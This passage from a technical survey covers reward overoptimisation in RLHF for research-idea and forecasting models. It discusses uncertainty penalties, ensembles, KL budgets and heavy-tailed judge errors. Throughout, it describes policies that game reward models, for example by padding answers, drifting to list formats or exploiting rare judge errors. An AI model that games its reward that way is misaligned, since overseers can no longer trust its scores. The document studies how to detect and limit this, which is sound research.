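AI ideas scored clearly higher than human ideas before execution but lost that lead afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more than those of human ideas on all four measures that both sets of reviewers used. Human ideas finished ahead on all four, but these final differences were not statistically significant when Si and colleagues counted each idea once.

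This is partly because proposals can promise things that never happen. One AI idea earned high scores for excitement partly because it planned a study with native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out used a language model instead, and a reviewer criticised the project for this. Six AI ideas lost a planned human evaluation in this way, but the gap remained when Si and colleagues excluded them. A larger reason is that reviewers tend to assume a proposed method will work, and can only see whether it did once the project is finished.

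Like the first set of reviewers, a judge that scores proposals rates ideas before they are executed. Training against it would reward ambitious plans whether or not they were practical, and that kind of consistent error calls for a higher KL coefficient. Scores for overall quality before and after execution also correlated only weakly, at −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones.

These correlations are very imprecise. With 24 ideas, a measured correlation of −0.09 is compatible with true values from about −0.48 to 0.32. A strong positive correlation is therefore unlikely, but a judge with a correlation of 0.3 could still be useful for mild optimisation. The ideas were all about prompting methods that one person could test within three months, so the results may not apply to larger projects. The scores after execution are reviewers' opinions and don't measure later influence.

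A sample of this size can show a large difference between two groups but can't trace a curve. Suppose the average scores of individual ideas have a standard deviation of 1 point, which is plausible because the standard deviation of single reviews was about 1.5. With 24 ideas from each of two checkpoints, a team could expect to detect a difference of about 0.8 points. Detecting a difference of 0.5 points would take 63 ideas from each checkpoint, or about 13,000 hours of work at 103 hours per idea. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, which comes to about $2,700 per idea before the costs of computing and reviews. Coding agents could reduce the labor, though in 2025 Si and colleagues considered them too unreliable for the task.

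With a budget for about 50 ideas, the team would learn most by comparing the reference model with the policy it plans to deploy. It should record the judge's scores before anyone starts work on the ideas. If the policy's ideas score much higher but do no better after execution, the judge's errors account for much of the gain, and the next run needs a larger KL coefficient or a better judge. If the policy's ideas do clearly worse after execution, the run has probably gone past the peak in true outcomes, although a comparison of two models can't show how far.

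## Rewards that subtract uncertainty

A judge can score most ideas well and still be badly wrong about a few. The KL penalty doesn't account for how reliable each score is. If two ideas are equally likely under the reference model, the penalty for moving towards either one is the same, even if one resembles thousands of past papers and the other resembles none. An *uncertainty penalty* lowers the proxy reward of outputs whose scores are unreliable. If it works, a team can limit the policy's movement mainly where the judge is likely to be wrong, and use a smaller β overall.

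The method needs an estimate of the judge's error and a weight that sets how much reward an output loses for it. Experiments since 2023 show that such a penalty can reduce overoptimisation, but it has no effect on errors that the estimate misses. None of those experiments involved true outcomes that took months to arrive.

### Three forms of the penalty

The most common way to estimate a judge's uncertainty is to train several judges, called an *ensemble*, and measure how much they disagree. If k judges give an output the scores r₁ to r_k, the first form of the penalised reward is

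mean(r₁, …, r_k) − λ × variance(r₁, …, r_k)

The weight λ sets how much reward an output loses per unit of disagreement. (It has nothing to do with the mixing weight λ in the previous section.) The second form uses the most pessimistic judge:

min(r₁, …, r_k)

This method doesn't require choosing a weight, and one accurate low score is enough to stop the policy from exploiting the other judges' mistakes. However, a good idea will get a low reward if any judge mistakenly scores it low.

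The third form needs only one reward model. The last layer of such a model represents each output as a list of numbers, the embedding e, and multiplies it by a list of weights to get the reward. The penalised reward is

reward − b × √( eᵀ M⁻¹ e )

where M sums the products e eᵀ over the training outputs, plus a small constant on the diagonal, and b sets the size of the penalty. With a single feature that equals 1 for n training outputs, M is about n, so a new output with that feature loses b/√n. It loses b/10 if the feature appeared 100 times in training, and about b if it appeared once.

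Suppose five judges score two follow-ups to the same paper. One extends a familiar method, while the other combines two fields that rarely cite each other.

| | Familiar idea | Unusual idea |
|---|---|---|
| Five scores | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 3.0, 3.0, 2.5, 2.5, 1.0 |
| Mean | 2.00 | 2.40 |
| Variance | 0.004 | 0.54 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 2.00 | 2.13 |
| Mean − 1 × variance | 2.00 | 1.86 |
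| Lowest score | 1.9 | 1.0 |

The unusual idea has the higher mean and still scores higher at λ = 0.5, but the familiar idea scores higher once λ passes about 0.75. If the reference model writes both ideas equally often and β is 0.5, the exact solution makes the unusual idea 2.2 times as likely as the familiar one without a penalty, and 0.76 times as likely at λ = 1.

The reversal helps only if the fifth judge is right. The argument for the penalty is that training favors high scores, so the uncertain ideas it finds will be overestimated more often than underestimated. The drawback is that the policy will also miss some good unusual ideas.

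### Ensembles with noisy labels

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested the first two forms in a setup much like that of Gao and colleagues. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the true reward and labelled pairs of responses from a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. In one condition, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They trained five proxy reward models on the same data, changing only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples.

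The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 samples, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. With clean labels, ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxies raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single proxy. With noisy labels, the gain was up to about 75%. Using the mean score of the five proxies still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy, but using the lowest score or penalising variance did not.

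Overoptimisation was harder to control under reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the two conservative rewards reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, with β at 0.01, prevented it with almost no loss of gold reward. A single proxy needed a β of 0.2, and its final gold reward was clearly lower. This is the most direct evidence that an uncertainty penalty can greatly reduce the KL coefficient needed.

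Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the proxies disagreed. With noisy labels, the variance among the proxies grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on their mean, but only about 20% when it trained with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. Most values of λ they tried gave similar results, and four or five proxies were enough.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were small even for 2023. The design also favoured the method. The label errors were random, whereas citation counts have errors that would bias all five proxies in the same direction. For their main comparison, the researchers also chose each method's KL coefficient by its final gold score, which a team with late outcomes can't see.

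### A bound from a single reward model

Running five large judges during training takes a lot of compute. *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) derives the last-layer bound above, which needs little more compute than running one judge. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network, so experiments are needed to tell how useful the bound is in practice.

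They trained 7-billion-parameter policies and proxies against a 13-billion-parameter gold model, and reversed 30% of the proxies' training labels at random. During training, they compared each uncertainty estimate with the gap between proxy and gold reward. The last-layer bound's correlation with the gap was 0.984 on dialogue and 0.994 on summaries of Reddit posts. For an ensemble of three 7-billion-parameter proxies, the correlations were 0.980 and 0.909. For three 3-billion-parameter proxies, they were 0.787 on dialogue and −0.594 on summaries, where the proxies' disagreement tended to fall as the proxy's error grew.

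The highest correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because uncertainty and the reward gap both rise during training, and any two quantities that rise together will correlate strongly. The correlations therefore support using the bound as an alarm during a run, but they don't show that it can identify the unreliable ideas among eight proposals for the same prompt, as a penalty must.

Zhang and colleagues also proposed AdvPO, a less severe way to use the bound. The bound defines a range of plausible final-layer weights. AdvPO finds the weights in that range that give the policy's outputs the lowest average reward relative to a set of reference responses, and trains the policy to increase its reward under those weights. The same weights apply to every output, whereas an ordinary penalty uses the worst case for each output separately. In effect, an output loses reward when it is unfamiliar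 in the direction the policy as a whole is drifting.

In a more realistic test, the proxy was trained on human preferences and β was set to 0.05. GPT-4 compared the results, and people settled the cases where it was inconsistent or declared a tie. On 100 Reddit posts, AdvPO's summaries beat those from ordinary PPO 75% of the time and lost 18%. Much of this advantage seems to come from the reference responses. When PPO used them too, AdvPO won 55% and lost 39%, a difference that chance could explain. Without them, AdvPO did far worse. PPO with the bound subtracted from each output's reward, and no reference responses, won 50% against ordinary PPO and lost 30%. For an idea model, follow-up papers that later did well could serve as reference responses.

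A team must also decide which outputs count as familiar. Zhang and colleagues measure distance from the reward model's training data, while *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures it from the reference model's outputs. A reward model trained on published papers may already be unreliable on the reference model's proposals. Only the first measure would detect this, because the second treats those proposals as familiar by definition.

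### What newer models add

Work from 2025 and 2026 has done more to improve estimates of uncertainty than to test them in training. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama 3 reward model to predict a range for each reward, then adjusted the ranges on held-out data so that about 90% contained the observed reward. On the half of the test responses with the narrowest ranges, the predictions explained 54%, 79% and 99% of the variation in three datasets, compared with 40%, 63% and 88% for an ensemble on the half where it was most confident.

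Pan and colleagues use the width of the range to shrink an uncertain output's influence on GRPO's update, instead of subtracting from its reward. This addresses a weakness of GRPO. In their example, a padded answer mistakenly scores 20, which raises the group's average to 9, so training pushes the policy away from a good answer that scored 8. But shrinking the padded answer's influence only slows the policy's movement towards it, so a long run could still get there. A large enough subtraction from its reward would push the policy away from it.

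The paper's abstract claims less reward hacking, but its experiments only test reward predictions for fixed responses, and it leaves most testing in reinforcement learning to future work. Its held-out data comes from the same distribution as the training data, so ranges that are accurate on that data may be too narrow after the policy has moved.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tests whether an uncertainty penalty improves the choice of outputs in best-of-n with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, where the true reward is whether the answer is correct. It trains a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features and treats a large mismatch as a sign of an unfamiliar response. This worked much better than the older technique of reproducing the features of a random network, so a reward model's learned features seem to help identify the outputs it can't score well.

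*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) uses an ensemble of three reward models, each with 1.7 billion parameters, to study policies that train first on stored preferences and then with reinforcement learning. It reports that a stronger anchor in the first stage can make reward hacking worse in the second. Teams that train this way therefore can't assume that a conservative first stage will protect the second.

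*RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ensembles and related methods, and finds that the reward model's size and starting point matter most. It recommends starting from a model already tuned to predict rewards. For a team with one judge and a limited budget, a better starting model would probably help more than a more elaborate penalty.

### Errors that every judge shares

Disagreement among judges can reveal only the errors they don't share. Suppose each judge's score is the true value, plus a shared error c, plus an error of its own. Adding judges averages out their individual errors but doesn't reduce c. Since c shifts every score equally, it doesn't affect the variance between judges either. If c is 0.5 for fashionable topics, the average score of five hundred judges will still be about 0.5 too high on those topics.

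When judges' errors are partly shared, their disagreement also understates the uncertainty in their mean score. If the errors have variance τ² and correlation ρ, the variance among the judges' scores averages (1 − ρ)τ², while the error of their mean has a variance of at least ρτ². At ρ = 0.8, the variance among the scores averages 0.2τ², and the variance of the mean's error is at least four times as large.

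Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) showed in *Helping or Herding?* that this happens in practice. They pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times per task to produce 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models in each group were almost equally accurate on held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 summaries or dialogue responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. Models that shared their pretraining agreed more, including on outputs that the others rated poorly.

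Ensembles with varied pretraining therefore did better. Choosing the best of 64 Reddit summaries by such an ensemble's mean score beat the untuned policy 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, the evaluator's score fell most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles that had varied pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that the choice between the mean and more conservative rules made little difference, though using the lowest score generally did worse. Their results suggest that a team should make its reward models more varied before working on the form of the penalty.

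Even the members of varied ensembles shared weaknesses. In the dialogue task, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, leaving fewer claims that could be wrong. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so there was little disagreement to penalise. According to the paper, ensembles underestimate uncertainty far from their training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong way.

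We can infer which errors citation judges are likely to share from how their labels arise, but these inferences are not measured results. Five judges trained on the same early citation counts would share the biases described earlier, in favour of fashionable topics and against papers that become influential late. They would also have been trained almost entirely on finished projects, so all five could overrate an ambitious proposal that nobody can carry out, as reviewers did in the experiment by Si and colleagues. If the judges start from similar language models, they may also favour abstracts written in the style of those models.

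Training the judges on different data fixes some of this. A common method is to train each judge on a random resample of the data, which leaves out about 37% of the papers. If one lucky paper is the only evidence for a topic, there is a 90% chance that at least one of five judges is trained without it, and their scores for similar ideas may then differ. Judges trained on identical data would all learn from the same fluke. The drawback is that each judge gets less data, which is why Coste and colleagues used the full dataset for every proxy.

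Resampling can't remove a bias that runs through all the citation counts, so a team would need other kinds of evidence. It could train one judge on citations, a second on peer review scores and a third on the results of projects that people carried out. Differences between the first and third judges' scores would be especially useful, because they could expose ideas that attract attention but don't work. But scores would also differ because the judges predict different things, so the team would have to convert the scores into predictions of the same true outcome before interpreting the variance as error.

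Cost will limit how many base models a team can use. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes cheaper ensembles that share one large model and vary only small added parts. It cites a comparison in which adapters spread through the model prevented reward hacking better than separate final layers. These judges still share their pretraining, so they aren't a substitute for judges built on several base models, but they suit a team that can't afford those.

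### Chance in the outcome needs no penalty

A judge's assessment of an idea can be uncertain for two reasons. There may be too little data on similar ideas, in which case more would help. Or the outcome may depend on luck, such as whether a rival group publishes first, and more past data would not remove the uncertainty. Researchers call the first kind *epistemic* uncertainty and the second *aleatoric*. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) defines the epistemic part as the gap between a model and an ideal one with nothing left to learn.

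Only epistemic uncertainty calls for a penalty. If the goal is a high average outcome, a known 50% chance of a large success is worth exactly half that success. Subtracting more because the result is unpredictable would train the policy to propose safe, dull research. (A team that really does dislike risk should include that in its definition of the true outcome.)

An ensemble can separate the two if each judge predicts a probability. Suppose five judges estimate the chance that an idea will be highly cited.

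| | All judges say 70% | Judges say 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean forecast | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Variance from chance, average of p(1 − p) | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Variance between judges | 0 | 0.02 |
| Total variance | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The total is the same in both columns, because for a yes-or-no outcome it depends only on the mean forecast. A penalty on the total would therefore reduce both ideas' rewards equally, while a penalty on the variance between judges would reduce only the second idea's reward.

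How uncertainty is estimated therefore matters more for late, noisy outcomes than for ordinary preference data. RewardUQ and the survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) both point out that reward models that predict a mean and a variance mostly capture randomness in the outcomes. Ensembles and Bayesian methods aim to measure the model's lack of knowledge. The ranges that Pan and colleagues predict must cover the observed reward, so they include both kinds of uncertainty. With a judge trained on citation counts, the ranges would be widest for ideas with a small chance of enormous influence, even if the judge estimated that chance perfectly.

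### How λ and β interact

With a variance penalty, the exact solution becomes

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp( [mean − λ × variance] / β ) / Z

Lowering β magnifies the mean and the penalty equally, so λ determines which outputs the policy moves towards and β determines how far it moves. A lower β therefore worsens the damage from a wrong λ. With λ = 1 in the earlier example, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the odds of the unusual idea from 0.76 to 0.26. With λ = 0.5, the same change raises them from 1.3 to 3.7.

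Like β, λ depends on the scale of the reward, but in the opposite direction. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the mean by 10 and the variance by 100, so λ has to be ten times smaller to keep the same ranking, while β has to be ten times larger to keep the same policy.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, propose a rule that ties the two together. They imagine an adversary who can replace the judges' distribution of scores with a worse one, but pays β times the KL divergence between the two. The policy's reward in the worst case is

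−β × log( average of exp(−r/β) )

When β is very large, this equals the mean score. As β approaches zero, it approaches the lowest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, it is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which gives

λ = 1 / (2β)

The rule makes intuitive sense, because a weakly anchored policy can exploit the judge's errors more and so needs a larger penalty. But at small β the penalty can be much too large. At β = 0.1, λ is 5 and the unusual idea's reward drops to 2.4 − 2.7 = −0.3, although no judge scored it below 1.0 and the full formula gives 1.16. At the β of 0.001 that Tong and colleagues used for their idea model, λ would be 500.

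Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the adversary's β needn't match the policy's and say they set the two equal for simplicity. The rule also requires the variance to measure the judge's error accurately. With five judges, the estimated variance has a typical relative error of about 71% even if everything else is right, so training can favour outputs on which the judges agree only by luck. The paper offers no experiments, so the rule is better treated as a starting value than as a way to avoid tuning.

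If the judges are equally unsure about every idea for a prompt, perhaps because the prompt concerns a field missing from their training data, changing λ has no effect. The penalty subtracts the same amount from each idea's reward, so the differences between rewards stay the same. A team could instead raise β for that prompt, as *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* recommends when a reward model is highly uncertain, or leave the prompt out.

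The opposite problem is that judges' scores can differ even when the judges agree. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences in score between outputs for the same prompt, so two judges can rank every idea identically and still give scores that differ by a constant. That constant would add to the variance and look like uncertainty. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a term to the training objective that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. A judge that ranks ideas by their share of wins, like the one Tong and colleagues used, avoids the problem because the shares always average one half.

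### Checking λ against resolved cases

An uncertainty penalty adds a second weight, λ, that must be chosen along with β. Choosing λ by training at several values and comparing true outcomes would run into the same delay as choosing β, and a full grid over both would need many more runs. Zhang and colleagues chose the size of their bound from four values by looking for one that kept uncertainty stable late in training, then taking the best reward on validation prompts. A team could do this without true outcomes, but stable uncertainty shows only that the penalty restrains the policy, and the uncertainty estimates could still be inaccurate.

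A team can check λ without a new training run for every value. The check needs outputs with known outcomes that the judges haven't trained on, such as forecasts from a replayed past period. For each output, the team records the judges' mean score, the variance of their scores and the log-ratio log[p(y)/p₀(y)], which shows how much more likely the trained policy is than the reference model to write that output. The team then groups the outputs by log-ratio and compares the average score with the average outcome in each group. Averaging cancels most of the chance variation. The table uses invented figures on a scale from 0 to 1.

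| | Near the reference model | Far from the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Average outcome | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Overestimate | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Average variance between judges | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| λ that would remove the overestimate | 1 | 5 |

A team that pooled its data would probably have mostly outputs from the first group and settle on a λ near 1. That value would remove only 0.04 of the 0.20 overestimate in the second group, far from the reference model. The team should choose λ using the second group, because training moves the policy toward outputs like those. With yes-or-no outcomes, about 400 independent cases per group would measure each overestimate with a standard error of at most 0.025. A new λ will also change which outputs the policy writes, so the team should repeat the check on a policy trained with it.

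The penalty must also fall on the right outputs, so a matching average isn't enough. Within each group, the team should check that the overestimate grows with the variance. For judges that compare pairs, RewardUQ also measures the share of pairs on which a judge is confident and wrong. When citations decide the winner, some of those failures will be bad luck, so it is better to test the judge's probabilities. Among pairs where the judge's lower bound on one paper's chance of winning is 80%, that paper should win at least 80% of the time.

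Research ideas far from the reference model have the fewest known outcomes. A few dozen completed projects could reveal a large overestimate but couldn't set λ precisely. If the judges overrate these distant ideas without disagreeing about them, raising λ will mostly penalise other ideas, and the team will have to rely on β or on a limit to the total KL distance.

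## Divergence budgets fixed in advance

A *KL budget* is a limit on KL distance that a team sets before training starts. The team can enforce it by adjusting β, stopping the run, or both. True outcomes may take a year to arrive, but the team can measure KL distance after every update to check whether the policy is within budget. Choosing the size of the budget is harder. A team that knows how large the judge's errors are can calculate a minimum real gain for small budgets, but a few enormous errors can make that calculation useless.

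### The same β gives different distances

The same β can produce different distances, because distance also depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the scale of the reward. In the bell-curve model, if the reward has 20% more spread than in the calibration run, the distance is 44% greater at the same β.

The learning rate can matter even more, as Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026) found in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter web agent on MiniWoB, a set of small browser tasks such as clicking and typing. Their 18 GRPO runs varied the learning rate, β, the random seed, the starting model and the clipping of updates. The reward was 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, so there was no judge to exploit. The table shows success over 55 test episodes for runs that began from the supervised model.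 Some rows average several seeds.

| Learning rate | KL coefficient | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 49.1% |
| 0.000003 | 0 | 52.7% |
| 0.000005 | 0 | 49.1% |
| 0.00001 | 0 | 33.3% |
| 0.00001 | 0.10 | 50.9% |
| 0.00002 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.00002 | 0.05 | 49.1% |

With no KL penalty, training did the agent no harm at the lowest learning rates and ruined its performance at the highest. The small gain at a learning rate of 0.000003 was probably luck, because six training seeds averaged 49.7%. At 0.00002, adding a β of 0.05 returned the agent to its starting level, and its result matched the supervised model's on every test episode. Raising the learning rate gradually and then lowering it prevented the damage at moderate rates. Larger groups made the damage appear sooner.

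Gan and colleagues measured how far the model's weights moved, which is a poor substitute for KL distance. The weights moved about twice as far in the run with a β of 0.05 as in the runs that failed at the same learning rate.

Its success rate doesn't prove that the KL distance was small either. The tests always took the agent's most likely next token, and in the runs with a KL penalty that token stayed the same as in the supervised model. But next-token entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability, rose from about 0.01 to between 4.9 and 7.7. Text sampled from those runs would probably have looked quite different from the supervised model's. A team should therefore measure KL on sampled outputs, at the temperature it trains with.

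### Adjusting β to hold a target

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL distances. For some experiments they therefore chose a target distance and let a simple controller adjust β:

error = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

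new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

With a target of 8 nats, a policy at 9 nats has an error of 0.125, so β rises by 1.25%. At 12 nats the error would be 0.5, but the limit reduces it to 0.2, so β rises by 2%, the most it can change in one update.

The controller needs a long run to work, because it takes at least 35 updates to double β and at least 117 to raise it tenfold. Ziegler and colleagues trained on 2 million outputs in batches of at most 1,024, which allows about 1,950 updates at one per batch. Tong and colleagues' idea model may have trained on only about 30 batches, in which this controller could raise β by at most 81%. A run that short has to start with roughly the right coefficient, which the team can estimate by dividing the proxy reward's standard deviation by √(2 × target).

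In *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) used the same controller to compare training methods fairly. They trained models on a weighted mix of helpfulness and harmlessness rewards and held each model at a target KL of 0.1. Changing the reward weights can change the scale of the combined reward, so a fixed β could have left the models at different KL values.

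A controller reacts only after the policy has moved. It keeps raising β while the policy is beyond the target, even if the policy is already returning, so β can end up too high. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes a PPO run with an adaptive controller, starting at β = 0.05, in which the reward began to fall midway. The paper attributes the drop to the policy having moved so far that the KL penalty dominated the reward. The score came from the reward model used in training, so the drop is evidence of instability but not of worse true outcomes.

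The alternative is a hard stop, which ends training when the policy reaches the budget. It needs no tuning and removes the temptation to keep training at the limit, where the proxy reward can rise only if training finds a different policy at the same distance. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given distance but not the gold reward, so it acted like early stopping. If that holds for a citation judge, extra training at the limit would mostly exploit the judge.

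A team can also combine a KL coefficient with a divergence budget. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used an adaptive controller with starting coefficients from 0.2 to 0.4, then discarded any run that finished at a KL above 20, because larger values tended to come with repetitive text that exploited the reward. Stopping those runs at 20 would have saved some compute. When outcomes arrive late, a reasonable default is to estimate β from the formula, keep it fixed, and stop at the budget even if the proxy reward is still rising.

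Measurement error is a small problem here. In the bell-curve model, the log-ratio of a single output has a standard deviation of √(2 × KL), which is 4 nats when the KL is 8 nats. Averaging 1,000 outputs gives a standard error of about 0.13 nats.

### Per token, per answer or per decision

A divergence budget should specify whether it applies per token or to the whole answer, because the per-token average can be hundreds of times smaller than the total. Ziegler and colleagues set a target of 8 nats for a whole 24-token continuation, which averages a third of a nat per token.

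The budget should cover everything that is judged by a single reward and a single true outcome, such as a whole research proposal. If an agent makes 30 decisions before anyone can judge the result, the budget covers all 30, so 0.1 nats per decision adds up to 3 nats. The environment's responses add nothing to the total, because the environment reacts to a given action in the same way whichever model chose it.

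A forecaster may write several hundred tokens of reasoning before it gives a probability, and only the probability affects its score. The KL divergence between the two models' probabilities can't exceed the divergence between their complete outputs. A budget on the complete output therefore limits both, though it may be stricter than necessary.

### How much of the gain is guaranteed

Define the judge's error on an output as its score minus the output's true value, meaning the average outcome after luck has evened out. Training raises the average score, but some of the rise may come from higher errors:

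true gain = proxy gain − rise in average error

We need a limit on how far the average error can rise within the budget. Suppose that under the reference model the error is *sub-Gaussian* with parameter s, which roughly means that large errors are no more common than under a bell curve with standard deviation s. Formally, for every number t, the average of exp(t × (error − average error)) is at most exp(s²t²/2). (Here s describes the judge's error. In the formula for choosing β, it was the spread of the judge's scores.)

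The proof of the exact solution showed that no policy can make expected reward minus β × KL larger than β log Z. That holds for any reward, including the error itself. Using the error minus its average as the reward, and setting β = 1/t, gives

rise in average error ≤ KL/t + s²t/2

The right side is smallest at t = √(2 × KL)/s, which gives the first guarantee:

true gain ≥ proxy gain − s × √(2 × KL)

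The bound assumes the worst case, in which the policy spends its whole budget on increasing the judge's errors.

Suppose a judge gives each idea a 0 or a 1, half of the reference model's ideas get a 1, and s is 0.3. The table shows the exact solution as β falls.

| Share of ideas scoring 1 | KL distance (nats) | Proxy gain | Largest rise in error | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
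| 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

The guaranteed gain is about 0.11 at 0.19 nats and 0.15 at 0.5 nats. It then stops rising, because the judge's scores have little room left to improve while the possible error keeps growing. A team that wanted the largest guarantee would set the budget at about 0.5 nats, which corresponds to a β of 0.34. In ordinary training, some of the KL comes from changes that don't affect the score, so the guaranteed gain will be smaller. The team can put the measured proxy gain and KL into the formula during the run and stop when the result stops rising.

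The guarantee can fail if s is set too low, and the standard deviation of the error can be far too low a value for s. Suppose the judge overrates 1% of ideas by a full point and is otherwise exact. The error's standard deviation is 0.10, but the smallest valid s is about 0.33. A policy that learns to write only those ideas diverges by log 100, or 4.6 nats, and its average error rises by 0.99. A team that checked the judge on 100 resolved cases would have a 37% chance of seeing none of these mistakes.

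Luck causes the opposite mistake, because a team that subtracts observed outcomes from scores measures the judge's error and luck together. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.3 and luck has one of 0.4, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5. With s at 0.5, the guaranteed gain in the example is never positive, so the team would wrongly conclude that no training was safe. It should estimate the variance due to luck and subtract it from the variance of the differences.

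### When a few errors are enormous

No finite s exists if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward at a KL distance arbitrarily close to zero. If the true reward has thin tails, such a small distance allows almost no gain in true reward.

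Suppose the chance that the reference model's output has an error above x is 1/x³, for x of at least 1. A policy behaves like the reference model, except that one output in 1,000 has an error above 1,000. The reference model produces such an output once in a billion times. Making it a million times more likely adds 13.8 nats to the log-ratio, but this applies to only one output in 1,000, so the KL distance is about 0.013 nats. The average error rises by 1.5. If the errors followed a bell curve with the same standard deviation, the rise at that KL distance could be at most 0.14.

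If one output in a million has an error above a million, the policy could raise the average error by the same 1.5 at a distance of only about 0.00003 nats, so reducing the budget from 8 nats to 0.1 would provide no protection.

A controller that holds KL at a target doesn't solve this. Kwa and colleagues argue that a policy at a fixed KL distance can raise its proxy reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, and stay within the limit by letting its other outputs get worse. They consider this likely based on a simplified model, but don't prove it. They also point out that policies with tiny KL distances are only one way to get a very high reward, so training might not find them.

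Their experiments suggest that ordinary reward models don't have this problem. The scores that a 7-billion-parameter reward model gave to 16,000 responses looked roughly bell-shaped. The researchers also searched for strange text that would score highly, but the text they found was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The evidence is indirect because they measured the distribution of scores, not of errors.

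Even with thin tails, more optimisation can make the outcome worse. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, true values follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The judge is exact on outputs more than 1 from the average, but its error on the rest, the ordinary outputs, has a standard deviation of 2. Among outputs that score above 5, ordinary ones outnumber truly excellent ones by more than 10,000 to 1. The average true value is therefore about 0.74 for outputs that score above 1, but only about 0.36 for those that score above 5. Kwa and colleagues say that the average returns to 0 in the limit, but with these numbers it approaches 1 and never exceeds it. A judge that recognises famous papers but guesses about the rest could make errors like these.

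### Citation counts and win rates

Citation counts are heavy-tailed. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) says that researchers often describe them with a lognormal distribution or a hooked power law, both of which allow rare papers with very high counts. A judge that predicted raw counts could also make heavy-tailed errors if it sometimes predicted thousands of citations for an idea that would get ten.

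The benchmark converts each count to a score from 0 to 100, with 60% of the weight on the logarithm of the count and 40% on the paper's percentile. A judge trained to predict this score and limited to the same range can't make an enormous error. But on the logarithmic part, going from 9 to 99 citations earns as much as going from 99 to 999. If a team cares about total influence, and a few papers account for most of it, the converted score undervalues those papers. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent that has no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses because its rewards are clipped.

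In Tong and colleagues' tournament of eight ideas, each idea's win rate lies between 0 and 1, however highly the judge rates it. GRPO's division by the standard deviation similarly limits any reward. In a group of eight, no output can score more than √7 (about 2.6) standard deviations above the average.

Bounded rewards stop one absurd score from dominating, but they don't make the judge more accurate. A fashionable, worthless idea can still win all seven of its comparisons. If the judge's win rates and the true win rates both lie between 0 and 1, the error spans a range of at most 2, so s is at most 1. A bound of 1 is far too large to guarantee a gain, so the team still has to show that s is small.

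### Penalising rare outputs more heavily

The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², measures distance in a way that makes rare exploits expensive:

χ² = the average of ( p(y)/p₀(y) − 1 )² over outputs y drawn from the reference model

In the heavy-tailed example, the policy that made one-in-a-billion outputs a million times more likely had a KL divergence of 0.013 but a χ² divergence of about 1,000.

The rise in average error equals the average, under the reference model, of (p/p₀ − 1) × (error − average error). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the product of the two root-mean-squares, which gives the second guarantee:

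true gain ≥ proxy gain − (standard deviation of the error) × √χ²

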